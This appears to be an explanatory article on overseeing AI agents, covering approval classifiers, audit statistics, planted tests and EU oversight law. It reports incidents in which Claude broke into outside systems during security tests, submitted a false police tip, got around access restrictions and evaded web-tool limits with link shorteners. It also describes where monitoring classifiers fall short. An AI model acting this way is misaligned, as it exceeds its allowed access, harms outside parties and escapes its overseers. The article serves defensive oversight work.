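Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This reduces interruptions, but the user's answer could have given the permission that the classifier must later infer. A company that wants a person to decide on particular actions should write a rule that always prompts for approval, because Claude Code applies such rules before the classifier.

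### Dividing the payments between software and a person

In the payments example, suppose an automated reviewer costs one cent per payment and has the launch version's error rates, missing 17% of harmful payments and flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. It passes every payment it flags to a clerk who makes no mistakes.

| Who checks the payments | Requests to the clerk per day | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|
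| Clerk checks new payees and unusual payments, nobody checks the rest | 100 | $1,400 |
| Software checks everything | 9 | $1,180 |
| Clerk checks new payees, software checks the rest | 17 | $707 |
| Clerk checks new payees and unusual payments, software checks the rest | 104 | $684 |

The software is most useful for the 900 routine payments, which weren't worth a clerk's time. Payments to new payees should still go straight to the clerk, because the software would miss 17% of the harmful ones, which would cost $510 a day, and having the clerk check all ten payments costs only $50 a day.

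Sending the unusual payments to the clerk as well saves another $23 a day but adds 87 requests. If those extra requests made the clerk even slightly less attentive, the saving would disappear. The rates come from coding, though, so a company would have to measure its own reviewer separately on each type of payment.

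## Checking whether the arrangement works

Suppose the company's clerk reviews the 100 unusual and new-payee payments each day, while the agent makes the 900 routine ones alone. The clerk's log shows which harmful payments the clerk stopped, but not which routine payments caused harm, because nobody checked those. If the agent began to misclassify payments to new payees as routine, the clerk would get fewer requests and find fewer problems, so the log would seem to improve. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order the definitive test only after a positive result on a simpler one, so they rarely learn which ill patients the simpler test missed.

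A company learns of some harm without a review. A supplier still waiting for its money will complain, but one that was paid twice may keep quiet. Counting only complaints therefore underestimates the harm by an unknown amount.

### Auditing actions that nobody reviewed

The remedy is to have someone thoroughly check a random sample of the unreviewed payments. If a share *p* of the unreviewed payments is harmful, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 / *n*. If an audit of 3,000 payments finds no harm, the company can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the unreviewed payments are harmful.

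But one in a thousand of this company's routine payments is harmful, so it should expect to find about three in 3,000 audits.

| Harmful payments found in 3,000 audits | Best estimate of the rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 8 | 0.27% | 0.48% |
| 9 | 0.30% | 0.52% |

The threshold for asking is 0.5%, so the company can keep letting routine payments through without review if it finds eight or fewer harmful ones. If it finds nine, it should audit more routine payments before deciding.

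At $5 each, 3,000 audits cost $15,000. Spread over 250 working days, that is 12 audits and $60 a day. A daily sample can also reveal a sudden change. Suppose a new kind of fraud raises the rate of harm among routine payments from 0.1% to 1% and costs the company an extra $8,100 a day. In 25 working days, the auditor checks 300 payments. If the company investigates whenever at least two of them are harmful, it has an 80% chance of noticing the fraud and a 4% chance of investigating when nothing has changed. But the fraud could cost $200,000 in those 25 days. Auditing 36 payments a day would give the same odds in just over eight days, for an extra $120 a day.

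These figures assume that the auditor recognises every harmful payment. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the upper limit after 3,000 clean audits rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The figures also assume that the sample is random. An auditor who picks suspicious-looking payments will find more harm per hour, but the company can't use those results to estimate how common harm is. It can do both kinds of audit if it keeps the results separate.

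The lottery also has to include every unreviewed action, and some are easy to miss. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of its agents' runs, had found three incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. A larger sample of the original 141,000 would not have found this incident because its transcript was not among them.

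Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is encouraging, although a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. A random audit would have added little here, because random audits are good for measuring fairly common mistakes, while finding very rare ones takes a targeted search. If Anthropic had checked 3,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts and found nothing, the upper limit on the rate of bad transcripts would still have been 0.1%, or 472,000 transcripts.

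### A false tip to the police

After looking for severe incidents, Anthropic searched for milder ones, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

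The sensitive form was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). It filled in the site's tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip.

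The tip had never reached the police, who found it marked as spam when they searched the website's records. The spam label prevented the harm but also hid the mistake, because no detective followed up the tip and discovered that it was false. If it had got through, detectives could have spent weeks on it before Anthropic called.

Monitors can miss a case like this because they are designed to catch more extreme behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. Filling in a public form on a page the model was supposed to visit doesn't meet any of those conditions. A rule requiring the agent to ask before sending anything to an outside organisation would have covered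 it.

The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell the police. A company should record these two delays separately because they have different remedies. Auditing more often shortens the first delay, and giving a named person a deadline for informing outsiders shortens the second.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, says the tools blocked every case in the report. But Anthropic had already found those cases, and the tools may do worse on ones it hasn't found. Rijo also notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or transcripts reviewed, so readers can't work out how often Claude used these workarounds. Readers also need the number of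 incidents to judge the tools. If there were ten and the tools blocked them all, the tools could still miss up to 26% of similar cases, at 95% confidence.

### Planting test requests

A company can measure a reviewer's catch rate by slipping in requests whose right answers it already knows. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The payments company could copy an old fraudulent invoice, change the details and put it among the clerk's ordinary requests.

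A few tests give only a rough answer. If the clerk catches 16 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. If the clerk catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%, but running 100 tests takes about five months at one per working day. The company may not need that much precision. Unusual payments are worth reviewing at any catch rate above 17%, so the first 20 tests would be enough to decide whether to keep reviewing them.

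Planted tests can do damage if the company runs them carelessly. The software has to cancel the planted payment whatever the clerk decides, and a suspicious clerk must not end up accusing a real supplier or calling the police. The company can prevent this by using fictitious suppliers and revealing the test as soon as the clerk responds. Revealing the test immediately also gives clerks feedback on their misses, which they otherwise rarely get.

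Clerks should know that the company plants tests, but not which requests are tests. If a missed test can cost someone their bonus, they may start to refuse anything slightly odd. The company should instead use the results to improve the requests and the workload. It should also include some strange but legitimate payments so that the tests measure false alarms.

The tests have to look like real requests, because otherwise they measure how well clerks spot tests. They should also appear at random points in the session, because a test given first thing every morning would miss a decline like the one among Anthropic's paid testers.

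The tests can also raise the catch rate they are meant to measure, because people overlook fewer harmful items when those items are more common. About six of the clerk's 100 daily requests are harmful, so one more makes little difference. But for someone checking routine payments, one test in every hundred requests would make harmful requests about eleven times as common, and the measured catch rate would be higher than the rate for a reviewer who gets no tests. A company that relies on the measured rate should therefore keep running the tests.

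A company can also test the whole arrangement by giving the agent false invoices. If the agent refers 90% of them to the clerk and the clerk stops 80% of those, the arrangement catches 72%. Testing the clerk alone would miss the 10% that the agent pays without asking.

### What to track

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging who reviewed each request, the action, the decision, and when the reviewer received and answered the request. It recommends checking these records periodically for signs of fatigue. The company should also log when the reviewer opened the request, because a request that took an hour to answer may have sat unopened for 59 minutes.

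| What to track | What it can reveal | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per person per day | Overload | Whether users have switched off the checks |
| Approval rate and reading time by position in the session | Fading attention | Planted tests at the same positions |
| Catch rate on planted tests | Whether reviewers stop harmful actions | False alarms on harmless tests |
| Success rate of actions the agent claimed were certain | Inflated certainty | The confidence the agent claimed |
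| Share of requests that changed the outcome | Over-escalation | The threshold for asking |

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a clerk is catching harmful payments, because most requests are harmless. A clerk who stops every harmful payment approves 94.3% of the day's 100 requests, one who stops half of them approves 97.2%, and one who reads nothing approves 100%.

The trend within a session can also be misleading. If the software shows the riskiest requests first, even an attentive clerk will approve more of the later ones. Reading time helps here because nobody can check an invoice in one second, but a clerk who leaves a request open while doing something else will appear thorough. Of the measures in the table, only the planted tests directly show whether the clerk stops harmful payments.

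The share of requests that changed the outcome includes payments the clerk refused or corrected. A low share doesn't necessarily mean that the agent asks too often, since even an attentive clerk will stop only about 3% of unusual payments. A falling share could mean either that fewer requests are harmful or that the clerk has stopped reading them.

The company should use the random audit, not complaints, to measure the success rate of actions the agent claimed were certain. Calibration tests before deployment can't show whether the agent's estimates have since drifted. Suppose the agent claims to be at least 99.5% sure of the payments it makes alone, but only 98% of those audited are fine. Each payment then carries $20 of expected harm, so a $5 review would be worth it. Comparing the audit with complaints also shows what share of failures is normally discovered, which a developer needs to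 know to set the training penalty for false claims of certainty.

### When reviewers disagree about what is risky

Audits and planted tests need a correct answer, but reviewers don't always agree on one. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan had three AI reviewers label the same 125 actions by a coding agent, with one told to be cautious, one to be pragmatic and one to be strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45.

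Their overall agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 is the agreement chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction matters most when harm is rare. Suppose two auditors check the same 1,000 payments and each flags ten, but only five are on both lists. They agree on 99% of the payments, mostly because nearly all payments are obviously fine. Their kappa (in the version for two people) is only 0.49, which better reflects their disagreement on two thirds of the payments that either one flagged.

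The exercise shows that a difference in risk tolerance alone can nearly double the number of actions that count as safe. It doesn't show how much real people disagree, because Turan assigned the reviewers their attitudes. Real people do disagree, though, and the three students who judged Pochampally's scenarios were unanimous on only about half of them.

Turan notes that the problem doesn't arise where the facts eventually settle the matter. In bank fraud, for example, a payment either reached the right account or it didn't. But whether the agent should have paid an invoice six weeks early is a question of policy, and two competent auditors could disagree about it indefinitely.

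The company can separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about acceptable risk by asking auditors what happened and what it cost, instead of whether the action was "risky". If auditors disagree about the facts, someone should investigate further. If they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, the people who bear the loss should decide, and the company should record the decision as a rule. Having two auditors independently check some of the same payments shows how often each kind of disagreement arises. Planted tests should use only cases on which experienced reviewers agree, because otherwise a clerk can fail for having a different opinion.

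### From symptoms to repairs

| Symptom | Signs | Likely causes | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-escalation | Requests change the outcome less often than the threshold requires, though reviewers pass their tests | Threshold too low; too large a reward for asking; agent can't look up facts; nobody has stated its limits | Recalculate the threshold; lower the reward; give the agent read-only access; state the limits in writing |
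| Rubber-stamping | Very short reading times; missed planted tests | Too many harmless requests; prompts that hide an action's effect; no feedback | Cut or group requests; show the effect; tell reviewers what they missed |
| Inflated certainty | Audits find more harm than the agent's estimates imply | Poor calibration; a reward for avoiding review; misreading evidence during a long task | Correct the estimates from past records; change the reward; get the estimate from a fresh copy of the model |
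| Users switching checks off | Broad "always allow" rules; busy users who send few requests | Constant prompts; blocks that don't explain what permission would be enough | Offer narrow standing permissions; use an automated reviewer; explain each block |

The timing of missed tests helps identify why reviewers rubber-stamp requests. If reviewers do well early in a session and badly later, they probably need fewer requests or shorter sessions. If they miss as many tests early as they do later, cutting the number of requests is unlikely to be enough. The company should then look at what the prompts show and whether reviewers have any reason to care about the answer.

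Standing permissions can reduce both over-escalation and the urge to switch off the checks, but they can also remove oversight that the company needs. AWS recommends limiting each one to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it easy to revoke. For riskier actions, it suggests either not allowing standing permissions or requiring someone to reconfirm them regularly. It also advises against letting a language model make the final risk rating if it reads the same untrusted material as the agent, since hidden instructions could cause it to rate the risk too low. Fixed rules should determine the final rating instead.

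A fix can also make harm harder to see. If the company raises the threshold to reduce the clerk's workload, the number of requests falls immediately and the clerk's catch rate may improve. Any additional harm will be among the payments the clerk no longer sees, so the company should audit more of those for a few weeks after the change.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse what the system does. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't set a minimum share of problems that overseers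 must catch.

These rules don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that filters job applications generally is.

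A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one of these standards had appeared, and it covers quality management.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision. A clerk who has full power to refuse payments but approves them all unread has most of the abilities on the list, yet stops no improper payments. Results from planted tests and random audits would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a log of approvals.
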